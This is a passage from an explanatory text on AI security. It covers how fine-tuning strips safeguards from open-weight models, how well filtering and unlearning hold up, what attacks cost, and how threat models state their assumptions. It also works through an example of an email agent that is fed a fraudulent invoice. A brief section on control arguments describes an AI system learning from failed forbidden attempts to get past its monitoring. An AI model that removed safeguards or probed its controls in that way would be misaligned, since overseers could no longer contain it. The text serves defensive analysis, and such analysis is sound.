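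The enclosure doesn't protect against mistakes in what the device is allowed to do. In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM coprocessor without opening it. They used a sequence of permitted commands that revealed more than the designers had intended, so the sensors had nothing to detect. IBM corrected the software.

Even a perfect enclosure protects only the chip inside it. If a developer distributes a model only in encrypted form and the keys never leave enclosed chips, the file is useless on any other chip. That protection ends if anyone obtains an unencrypted copy, because other chips will run it without checking anything. Open-weight models lack this protection from the start because their developers publish them unencrypted.

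## Can safety be built into a model's weights so that their holder cannot remove it?

An attacker who wants to flip a bit in a bank's model first has to gain access to the computer memory that holds it, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can change every weight on their own computer, as often as they like, and keep the version that works best. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer of such a model can't restrict access to it or control its inputs and outputs. The only safeguards that the holder can't simply leave out are therefore those in the weights.

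A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and whoever holds the weights can disable the refusal. Alternatively, the developer can keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Only this second approach is a form of inherent safety, because an attacker has no safeguard to disable and has to add the knowledge to the model.

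### Refusals and unlearning

The holder's main tool is *fine-tuning*, training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each *step* adjusts the weights once. Other researchers had already shown that a handful of steps could remove a model's refusals when Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took up the problem in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may remove the model's refusals without meaning to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites a likely reason, which is that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps.

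*Unlearning* is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning techniques have hidden this knowledge rather than removed it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best techniques. Since those examples don't contain the dangerous knowledge, it must still have been in the weights.

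### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make a safeguard expensive to remove. Their method, TAR, first adds an ordinary safeguard. It then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack $a$. TAR looks for the weights that minimise

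$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[L_{\text{attacked}}(a(\theta))\bigr]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

The first term is small if the model stays safe, on average, after simulated attacks, and the second is small if the model remains useful. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

Under Yudkowsky's formula for security, a design must withstand every attack. TAR minimises an average over the attacks its developers simulate, so a model can score well and still have a weakness that none of those attacks exploits. Tamirisa and colleagues met a related problem during development. With one choice of $L_{\text{attacked}}$, the model learned to disrupt only the beginning of an attack, and the simulated attacker quickly recovered. With another, the model resisted throughout the simulated attack. A test limited to the first few steps would not have distinguished the two models.

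"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests its method, TAR, against up to 26 attacks, including some added after they broke earlier versions, and reports that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps. It excludes attackers willing to spend a large share of the original training cost, on the grounds that they could train a model without safeguards instead.

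Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues retested TAR and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the evaluation, even a different random seed, could make an apparently durable safeguard fail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did not use TAR as a comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Qi's group and another group had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

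Part of the problem is that studies use different attacks, threat models and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) describes these differences and runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues removed the unwanted material from the data before training. Their stand-in for dangerous knowledge was biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

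Their software searched each training document for 6,178 specialist terms. More than 91% of documents contained fewer than two and went into the training data. The "strong filter" discarded all the others. The "weak filter" did the same for the main part of training. For the last part, which uses higher-quality text, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The weak filter therefore removed about 5% of the documents in that last part, and the strong filter about 9%.

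Searching for terms is crude. On one test set it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. It also takes little computation, and even the most demanding version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models' knowledge with an existing set of multiple-choice questions, but always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a completion test, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing scores 25% on that test too.

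| Model | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, the strongly filtered model scored no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed general ability, and the weakly filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model with that much knowledge, or on the far larger models that worry people most.

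O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the filtered subject. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood. The tests ended at 10,000 steps, so they don't show how much fine-tuning would break the safeguard. The researchers also caution that other attacks would probably have worked better.

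In the most informative comparison, the team fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biological threats. This quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a technique that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Like the ten unrelated examples that undid unlearning, the articles could bring back hidden knowledge, but they couldn't supply knowledge the filtered models lacked.

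The researchers also added false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. This didn't improve on filtering, and on several tests it backfired by raising the model's score.

### When the attacker supplies the document

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, because they could find in it the facts they had never learned.

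Write $K_{\text{weights}}$ for the questions that a model can answer from its training and $K_{\text{context}}$ for those that it can answer from the text it is given. Roughly speaking, it can answer any question in

$$K_{\text{weights}}\cup K_{\text{context}}.$$

Filtering removes a subject from $K_{\text{weights}}$, but the attacker chooses $K_{\text{context}}$. Kletz's principle that what you don't have can't leak applies to the weights, but anyone who has a document containing the missing facts can add it to the context. The developer can't remove the model's ability to use that document, because a model that couldn't learn from text in its context would be useless for ordinary work. Filtering therefore makes a model inherently safe only against the hazard of supplying the facts itself. Any further safety depends on the environment assumption that nobody gives the model those facts.

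Circuit breaking helped here, since models with it often failed to answer even when the summary contained the answer. But fine-tuning can disable this mechanism, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the summaries. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed tamper-resistant protection against supplied information as an unaddressed problem.

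How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on how hard the document is to find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find it, the attacker could have used the tool without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact in a single paper, but it is less convincing when the task is to find 50 papers, notice that two of them disagree and work out which one to trust. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and a model trained without material on a subject may be a poor searcher too. *Open Technical Problems* notes that nobody has tested this directly in large models. If such models do search poorly, filtering would protect against more than the summary test suggests, because in that test the researchers had already done the searching.

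Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's model, which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart and was easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. They suspect that filtering can keep out precise knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, because it comes from few documents. Rudeness or a willingness to help with anything doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can learn it from a few examples. Hacking probably falls in between, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

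### The strongest results of 2026

Two groups have since made filtered models harder to teach. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. A history of a war may contain one paragraph on treating wounds, and a document filter has to keep or discard the entire history. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

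The factor of 7,000 measures how much knowledge the model lacks, but an attacker cares how quickly the model can learn it. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models until they matched the unfiltered one, the model trained on data with words removed needed 13 times as many tokens as a model protected by unlearning. They also found that, under both safeguards, larger models need less fine-tuning relative to their original training, although filtering weakens more slowly as models grow.

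Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. At regular intervals during training, a step makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
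|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

Encouragingly, the ratio rises with model size, and it reached 20 for the largest model even though the researchers used a milder form of suppression on it. The absolute numbers are less encouraging, since at about three quarters of a word per token, 100,000 tokens is one short book and 2.09 million is about 20 of them. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small and that the attacker eventually succeeded against every method they tried.

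These numbers also seem to contradict O'Brien's. Filtering by document failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but was still holding after 300 million, 3,000 times as many, in O'Brien's. The two studies used different models, subjects, filters and definitions of success. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only has to make a small model as good at predicting medical text as another small model, while O'Brien's has to make the model answer specialist questions correctly. The number of tokens a safeguard withstands means little without knowing what the attacker was trying to achieve.

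The strongest result against durable safeguards concerns O'Brien's models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, first made a change to the weights that took little compute and left the model's answers the same but affected how fast the model learned. They then fine-tuned it for just 293 steps. In the table, training accuracy is measured on the material used in the attack, and held-out accuracy on material the model had not seen.

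| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The model in the last row had seen all the unwanted documents in training, yet in this test it recovered more slowly than the filtered model. Slow recovery therefore does not prove that the knowledge is missing.

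Rosati and colleagues go too far when they call O'Brien's results "simply artifacts" of the way the weights were written down. The filtered model that learned faster was still six points behind the unfiltered one on held-out material, although the gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each. They stopped at 293 steps, so they did not repeat the 10,000-step attack. Their result also does not explain why encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking but not filtering. In their discussion, they are more careful and say that the result limits what developers can certify, not whether filtering is useful.

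The mathematical part of the paper explains why a certificate is so hard to get. Suppose a model has a single weight $a$ and receives a number $X$ that is either 1 or −1. The right answer is $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. With $a=0$ it always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the answer. Its error is

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

which has a slope of −1 at $a=0$. A single step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then right every time. The knowledge was completely absent, but one step was enough to put it in because the rest of the model was ready for it. A language model that is good at general biology may be partly ready in the same way for the specialist material that a filter removed. Nobody can read off from the absence alone how long the attacker will need.

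### What the attacker has to pay

None of these safeguards makes misuse impossible, so the claims make more sense as estimates of how much data, computing and skill misuse requires. The studies mostly measured steps and tokens, so the last column of the table below is a judgement.

| Safeguard | Data | Computing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A few examples | A handful of steps | Basic fine-tuning |
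| Unlearning | As few as ten unrelated examples | Very little | Basic fine-tuning |
| TAR | Text on the subject | Hundreds of steps by its developers' account, less in later tests | Fine-tuning, and patience to vary the attack |
| Document filtering, 6.9 billion parameters | 300 million tokens of specialist text were not enough in O'Brien's attack | 34 GPU-hours were not enough in O'Brien's attack, but Rosati's results suggest cheaper routes | Fine-tuning, and judging specialist text |
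| Filtering and suppression, 1 billion parameters | About 2 million tokens of medical text | About 0.01% of the tokens used in training | Fine-tuning |
| Any filtering, if the attacker has the right document | That document | None beyond running the model | Finding the document and knowing what to ask |

Computing time is the smallest part of what an attack requires. O'Brien's attacks each took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour, each would cost $136. An attack with a hundredth as many steps would cost about $1.40, so a safeguard that lasts 100 times as long would add about $135 to the attacker's costs. O'Brien and colleagues likewise argue that anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment, code and expertise to run thousands more.

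Training data can cost far more. Another group spent over $200,000 assembling the question sets and papers that O'Brien's team used, though that sum also covered chemistry and cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect good training text. That estimate applies to knowledge that is scattered or secret. Medical papers are available free in a large public archive, and Glarou and Jaggi's attacker needs only a tiny part of it.

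The skill needed to remove a model's safeguards is the hardest requirement to estimate. It is also the most likely to fall, because people share software that automates fine-tuning, and AI systems can help with the rest of the work.

An attacker picks the cheapest method that works. If $c(a)$ is the full cost of attack $a$, the price of defeating a safeguard is

$$C=\min_{a\ \text{that works}}\;c(a).$$

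A successful attack shows that $C$ is no higher than what that attack required. Researchers can keep lowering the estimate of $C$, but they can't establish a minimum by testing alone, because one attack's failure doesn't rule out another's success. Rosati's result lowered the estimate for filtering without anyone having to retrain O'Brien's models.

Whether a given $C$ is enough depends first on who the attacker is. Needing $50,000 and a few months of expert work would stop nearly all pranksters and most lone amateurs, but it would hardly slow down a government or a well-funded group that wants a weapon. Filtering is most useful when a developer mainly fears people with little money and no specialist training, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most.

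It depends, secondly, on what else the attacker could use. Let $C_{\text{other}}$ be the price of the cheapest alternative, such as a different open-weight model that is as capable and has no filter. The safeguard then makes the attacker pay no more than

$$\min(C,\,C_{\text{other}}).$$

If an equally good unfiltered model can be downloaded for free, filtering this one adds no protection, however high $C$ is. Filtering therefore protects people only if the developers of all the leading open-weight models do it, or if the filtered model is well ahead of the others. The cost of training a new model is an upper limit on $C_{\text{other}}$. Each of O'Brien's models took about 15,600 GPU-hours to train, or roughly $62,000 at the same rental price. That is about 460 times the computing cost of the attack, but a determined group could afford it. The limit is much higher for a frontier model.

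If one attacker spends $50,000 restoring the knowledge missing from a model and publishes the result, everyone else can use it for free. The developer can't withdraw the published copies or repair the original model. Attacks also get cheaper as the price of computing falls. If the price of an attack halves every two years, $50,000 becomes about $6,000 after six years. A price that deters attackers at release may therefore stop deterring them while people are still using the model.

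*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, calls safeguards of this kind promising but early-stage. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found nothing in developers' public statements to suggest that they thoroughly test what their models can do once the safeguards are removed. Without such tests, a developer has no basis for estimating what removal would take. A cautious developer would therefore decide whether to release a model by assuming that the attacker has already removed its refusals and has the relevant documents available.

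## How should a threat model describe the environment a system assumes?

A developer who releases a model on the assumption that attackers have already removed its refusals has made a specific statement about what those attackers can do. Many safety claims come with no such statement, or with one that few people read. To judge a claim, a reader needs to know both sets in the formula for the conditional guarantee: the environments $E$ that the guarantee covers and the environments $A$ that the attacker can produce. The usual formats for stating assumptions differ mainly in which of these sets the author must describe.

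### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Windows 2000 passed an evaluation under the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for judging the security of computer products. It received Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4) on a scale from 1 to 7. Two kinds of document define what evaluators check. A *protection profile* lists the requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems. A *security target* lists the maker's claims about one product and the conditions under which those claims apply.

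An evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how confident a buyer can be that a product meets its requirements, whatever those are. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, who studied operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, gave the example of a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints it red could earn an EAL4 rating but would be useless to that customer. Shapiro thought Windows had a similar problem.

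The requirements came from the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had based on military criteria from 1985. The NSA wrote it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against accidental or casual breaches. The profile expressly excludes determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. It lists seven assumptions about the system's environment. The last column below adds an example of what would make each one false.

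| Subject | What the NSA assumed | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | The computers are in controlled facilities | A visitor left alone with a PC |
| Equipment | Nobody physically modifies the parts that enforce security | A technician who swaps a disk |
| Managers | Competent people run the system | A small firm with no IT staff |
| Administrators | They are not careless, negligent or hostile | One resentful administrator |
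| Users | They cooperate in a benign environment | An employee who wants to see colleagues' salaries |
| Connected systems | They have the same management and the same rules | A connection to the internet |
| Cables and peripherals | They are inside the controlled facilities | A printer in a public lobby |

Shapiro summed up by telling customers not to connect Windows to the internet, not to use email, and not to install software from anyone they didn't fully trust. He based this on the passage about hostile attackers, but the assumption about connected systems supports the advice about the internet more directly. By 2002 most offices let their staff browse the web, which put them outside the assumed environment $E$.

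The official report from NIAP, the American government programme that oversaw the evaluation, complicates his criticism. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes authorised users who are not trustworthy and may try to bypass the system's controls. The NSA had expected the same users to cooperate. A buyer worried about their own staff would have found conflicting assumptions about them in two official documents behind the same certificate.

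Shapiro also went too far when he compared an EAL4 evaluation to an audit in which nobody checks the numbers. NIAP reported that the evaluators ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and added their own tests. But more testing wouldn't have addressed his main point, because the tests measured whether Windows met the profile.

The Common Criteria require an author to describe rooms, staff and connections, which is more than most AI developers do. The NSA could still leave out the attacker. It derived its requirements from general policies, such as letting only authorised people in, and said that it therefore had no explicit threats to list. It did describe the environment's level of risk as "moderate". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called that word very unfortunate and attributed it to a kind of grade inflation among people who feared that assurance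 would look impossibly difficult. A rejoinder, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), pointed out that protection profiles are optional and complained that people often overstate what an EAL means.

A more important omission for attacks is that the evaluators examined Windows but not the offices that used it. The certificate therefore remained valid even if the assumptions were false for every customer.

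### Describing the attacker

Nuclear regulators start from $A$. A *design basis threat* describes the attackers a plant's owner must be able to stop. The version the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2007 includes trained attackers working in teams, an insider who helps them, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Commission confidentially gives owners the details, such as how many attackers to expect. It also stages mock attacks to test the guards.

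The regulator decides which attackers a nuclear plant must be designed to withstand, so the owner can't choose a weak one. But the owner can ignore any attacker stronger than the regulator describes. Since 1967, American owners have not had to design their plants to withstand attacks by enemy states, because defending the country is the government's job. In 2007 the Commission also excluded deliberate aircraft crashes, though two years later it told designers of new reactors to assess them. These exclusions are debatable, but the Commission at least said who was responsible for dealing with the attacks it excluded.

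Because the description is secret, outsiders can't judge how demanding it is. A description of the attacker also leaves out what the defence depends on. For example, an owner may know exactly how many people to expect at the fence and still have nobody watching the cooling system's air inlet.

The format would suit many AI products. The makers of an email assistant might specify an attacker who can send it any number of emails, knows how it works and has £10,000 to spend, but has no accomplice inside the customer's company. A buyer could then judge whether that description fits the attackers they face.

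### A zone where security works

Factories have separate standards for safety and security, and separate engineers who follow them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) tried to connect the two in a guide, IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019). The guide introduces the *security environment*, an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Safety engineers then analyse the plant assuming it is inside such an area.

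In the terms used here, the definition assumes that $A\subseteq E$. No attack can count against the safety analysis, because a successful attack would mean that the countermeasures were not effective, so the plant had no security environment and the analysis did not apply to it.

Shortly before the guide came out, Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety at Bielefeld University, criticised it on a mailing list. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, reduced the procedure to four steps:

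1. Analyse the security risks and choose countermeasures.
2. Call the collection of countermeasures the security environment.
3. Analyse the safety risks, assuming that security is taken care of.
4. Develop the rest of the system as usual.

Ladkin objected that nobody has to check whether the analysis in the first step is complete, even though the safety engineers in the third step rely on it. In the same discussion, Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, remarked that everyone would like such an environment, but that the definition doesn't help anyone build one or prove that they have one (Thomas, 2019, in *IEC TR 63069*).

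Ladkin preferred a format from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI also uses the term "security environment", but for a description that the author must set out in a table. The table covers the intended use, the physical surroundings, the users and connections, the assets, the security policies, and the threats and who would carry them out. Readers can see that an unlisted threat may not be covered. Ladkin noted that safety engineers can then no longer assume that security is assured, since the list may have gaps.

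There is a reasonable case for the IEC's approach, because a specialist in pressure valves can't also be a specialist in malware and the work has to be divided. But the division can leave a task unassigned. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, has a safety specification that requires a suitable security environment in the finished plant. The specification leaves security out of its compliance tests because it assumes that the underlying communication methods are secure enough. If the plant's builder also assumes that the tested product is secure enough, neither the builder nor the compliance tests will have covered its security.

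StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, argue that Triton, the first reported cyberattack on a plant's safety system, showed how an attack can invalidate a safety argument. Someone had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows changes. The assumption "all countermeasures are effective" was therefore false at that plant, but it would not have prompted anyone to check the switches. A technician can check a specific assumption, such as "the key is in the locked position except during maintenance", in a minute.

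### Justifying the assumptions

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. The developer first defines the whole system and its setting, then lists the outcomes that must not happen, and then justifies the assumptions about deployment. After that, the developer divides the system into parts, assesses each part, and assesses how the parts might cause harm together.

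The third step requires more than the Common Criteria do. The NSA could write that users cooperate, but a developer who follows Clymer and colleagues has to justify the assumption. Their two examples need very different justifications. A developer can support the claim that a model's weights are secure from people by hiring testers to try to steal them. The claim that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service is a prediction about how strangers will behave, much like the NSA's assumption about users. Signed terms don't support that prediction, because a company that plans to misuse the model will sign them too.

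The assumptions about the environment that a developer must justify depend on the type of safety argument. In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. This comes close to inherent safety and requires few assumptions about the environment. In a *control* argument, the developer claims that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe given the restrictions and monitoring around it, and so must justify relying on each of those measures.

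Some assumptions are hidden in the arithmetic. Suppose an AI system keeps attempting something forbidden, and let $P_s$ and $P_c$ be the chances that a given attempt succeeds or gets caught. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before any gets caught is

$$\frac{P_s}{P_s+P_c}.$$

If each attempt has a probability $P_s=1\%$ of succeeding and $P_c=19\%$ of being caught, the system has a 5% chance of succeeding before it is caught. But 80% of attempts fail without being caught, and the system may learn something about the controls from them. If one such failure raises $P_s$ to 10% and lowers $P_c$ to 10%, the chance from then on is 50%. Clymer and colleagues point out that the probabilities can depend on earlier attempts in this way, and suggest giving the system a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring them.

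The main weakness of the third step is that it provides no headings to fill in, so a developer may justify two assumptions thoroughly and overlook another. The Common Criteria's categories are old-fashioned, but an author who has to fill in "connected systems" will at least consider the internet.

### What AgentKernel says the attacker can't do

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a recent design for AI agents, states both the attacker's abilities and their limits. It proposes a layer of software between an agent and everything it uses, so that the agent can reach its language model, tools and stored data only through three *adapters* the layer controls. A remote registry issues each agent a signed identity card stating what it may do. When a tool runs, small monitoring programs in the operating system, called probes, stop it from opening any file or connection that is not on a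 prepared list.

The attacker may write anything the agent reads, supply malicious tools and plugins, plant false memories and impersonate other agents. The design must also handle an honest operator who sets permissions too broadly. The paper assumes five things are beyond the attacker's reach, and violating any of these assumptions "voids the corresponding guarantees". The right-hand column matches each assumption with a guarantee, stated elsewhere in the paper, that depends on it.

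| What the attacker can't do | A guarantee that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Forge digital signatures | Agents' identity cards are genuine |
| Extract private keys from the software layer | Signed records show which agent took an action |
| Bypass the three adapters | Everything the model reads carries a label of its source |
| Change the probes | Tools stay within their lists |
| Obtain the registry's signing key | Nobody can issue a false identity card |

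This is better than any of the older formats because a customer who finds a breach can look up what no longer holds. Zou and colleagues also say what would count as a breach. For example, the third assumption fails if the agent keeps a password that lets it reach a file directly. They list the trusted base and exclude physical attacks, measurements of timing or power use, and a compromised operating system, much as chip makers exclude physical attacks on their protected areas.

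The operator's mistakes show how a designer can sometimes remove an assumption instead of stating it. An action needs permission from the developer, the operator and the current context, so the agent may do only what is in

$$S_{\text{dev}}\cap S_{\text{ops}}\cap S_{\text{ctx}}.$$

If the developer allows an agent only to read mail and make payments, an operator who carelessly allows everything still can't enable it to delete accounts. The agent stays within the developer's limits even when the operator is careless, but the guarantee still depends on the developer being careful.

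The list of five assumptions still has gaps. When the agent saves something to memory, the design labels it according to the passages it came from. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs where one passage ends and another begins, and so get a label that grants too much trust. The labels therefore depend on dividing the text correctly, which the list doesn't mention. A breach can also spread further than "corresponding" suggests. The design derives the list of what a tool may open from the agent's identity card, so someone who stole the registry's key could issue a card with generous permissions, and the probes would then enforce a useless limit. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of the design depend on one another in this way.

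*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design but makes different assumptions. It has an agent declare what it needs before it starts, and gives it no means of doing anything else. Its threat model includes an attacker who passes information through the timing of requests, while *AgentKernel* excludes attacks based on timing. However, *AgenticOS* assumes that company policies and human approvals come from a trusted source, while *AgentKernel* allows for the operator's mistakes. Because both papers state their assumptions, a company can compare the two designs before testing either.

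### Who checks, and how often?

AgentKernel makes five assumptions but names no one responsible for keeping them true. This matters because an assumption that is correct when written can be false a month later. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not.

A written assumption would not have closed those gaps by itself. But suppose a test plan says that nothing inside the environment can contact a computer outside it, names the engineer responsible, and requires a check before every run. The engineer has a harmless program inside the environment try to connect to the outside. If it succeeds, the run doesn't start. As long as the check tries the route that is open, the testers learn about it before the AI can use it. The plan can also state which tests are too dangerous to run with isolation as the only safeguard.

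Scheduled checks also limit accidents more than attacks. If an engineer checks once a week, a route that opens by accident stays open for three and a half days on average, but an attacker who knows the schedule can open it just after a check and have the full seven days. Checking at unpredictable times removes that advantage.

### An agent that reads mail and pays invoices

A hypothetical company receives its invoices by email. A clerk asks an AI agent to go through the inbox and pay what is due. The agent can't access the bank account directly, so it sends each payment request to a separate program. This program checks the recipient against a list of approved suppliers, asks a manager to approve anything above £5,000, and pays out no more than £20,000 a day. The bank has its own limit of £50,000 a day.

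| Property claimed | Mechanism | Environment assumption | Who maintains it | Reach that breaks it | How a breach is noticed | What safety remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails can't give the agent new tasks | The agent fixes its steps before reading, as in CaMeL | The clerk's request contains no text from strangers | The clerk | What the agent reads, if the clerk pastes it into the request | A colleague reviews the agent's plans every evening | Supplier list, approval, both daily limits |
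| Money goes only to approved accounts | The payment program checks the supplier list | Staff phone a supplier on a known number before changing its details | The head of finance | People: someone deceives the staff | The head of finance reviews all changes every Friday | Both daily limits |
| No payment above £5,000 without approval | The payment program sends a request to the manager's phone | The manager reads each request, and nobody else can use the phone | The manager | People and devices: a stolen phone, or a tired manager | The company sends trial requests that the manager should refuse | Supplier list, both daily limits |
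| No more than £20,000 a day leaves the account | The payment program keeps a running total | The agent has no other way to pay | The IT department | Software: a bank password left where the agent can find it | Someone compares the bank statement with the program's log every day | The bank's limit |
| The payment program works as reviewed | The server runs only approved software | Nobody tampers with the server | The hosting company | The computer: a dishonest administrator | The same daily comparison, on a different computer | The bank's limit |

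Suppose a criminal emails an invoice in the name of a real supplier, with a new account number. The agent believes it and submits a payment, but the payment program rejects it because the account isn't on the list. So far the criminal has controlled only what the agent reads, and the claim in the second row holds however well the email is written.

The criminal then writes to the finance staff and asks them to update the supplier's details. If someone does so without phoning the supplier, the assumption in the second row is false, and the payment program will pay the criminal. The last column of that row omits approval because the manager would see a familiar supplier's name and probably approve the payment. The criminal may not need the manager's approval anyway, since four payments of £5,000 a day don't require it.

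The last two columns put a limit on the loss. If $c$ is the daily limit and $d$ the number of working days until somebody notices and stops the payments, then

$$\text{loss}\le c\,d.$$

With a review every Friday, a criminal whose account goes on the list just after the review has five working days and can take £100,000. A review every evening limits the loss to £20,000. The company can therefore cut its worst loss by four fifths without changing the agent, which it might not have noticed if the table had ended with the mechanism.

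The last column is the easiest to get wrong. Write $N_j$ for the set of assumptions that safeguard $j$ needs. If assumption $a$ fails, safeguard $j$ remains only if

$$a\notin N_j.$$

The supplier list, the approval request and the running total are all part of the payment program, so they all depend on the assumption in the fifth row. An administrator who takes over the server gets past all three. Only the bank's limit remains, because the bank enforces it on its own computers. Someone who filled in the fifth row without tracing these dependencies would probably have written "supplier list" in its last column.

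The table also shows which claims are missing. For example, a genuine supplier who charges for goods that never arrived will get paid even if every row is true. To prevent this, the company needs a mechanism that compares invoices with delivery notes. The table then needs a row for that mechanism, including an assumption about who writes the delivery notes.

Zhao and colleagues also call for human confirmation before an agent transfers money. To fill in the "who maintains it" column, the company has to check whether the person confirming can do the job. If the manager gets 60 requests a day, the company should probably treat the assumption in the third row as false.

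### Defining the attack away

Listing conditions in seven columns may seem to favor the developer, because each added assumption makes $E$ smaller and the claim easier to defend. If the assumptions rule out every possible environment, $E$ is empty and the guarantee is true of any system. Even when $E$ is not empty, a developer whose agent has paid a criminal can point to the second row and blame the finance staff.

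Clymer and colleagues cite two earlier sources for this objection. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson warned that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would look for ways the system could fail.

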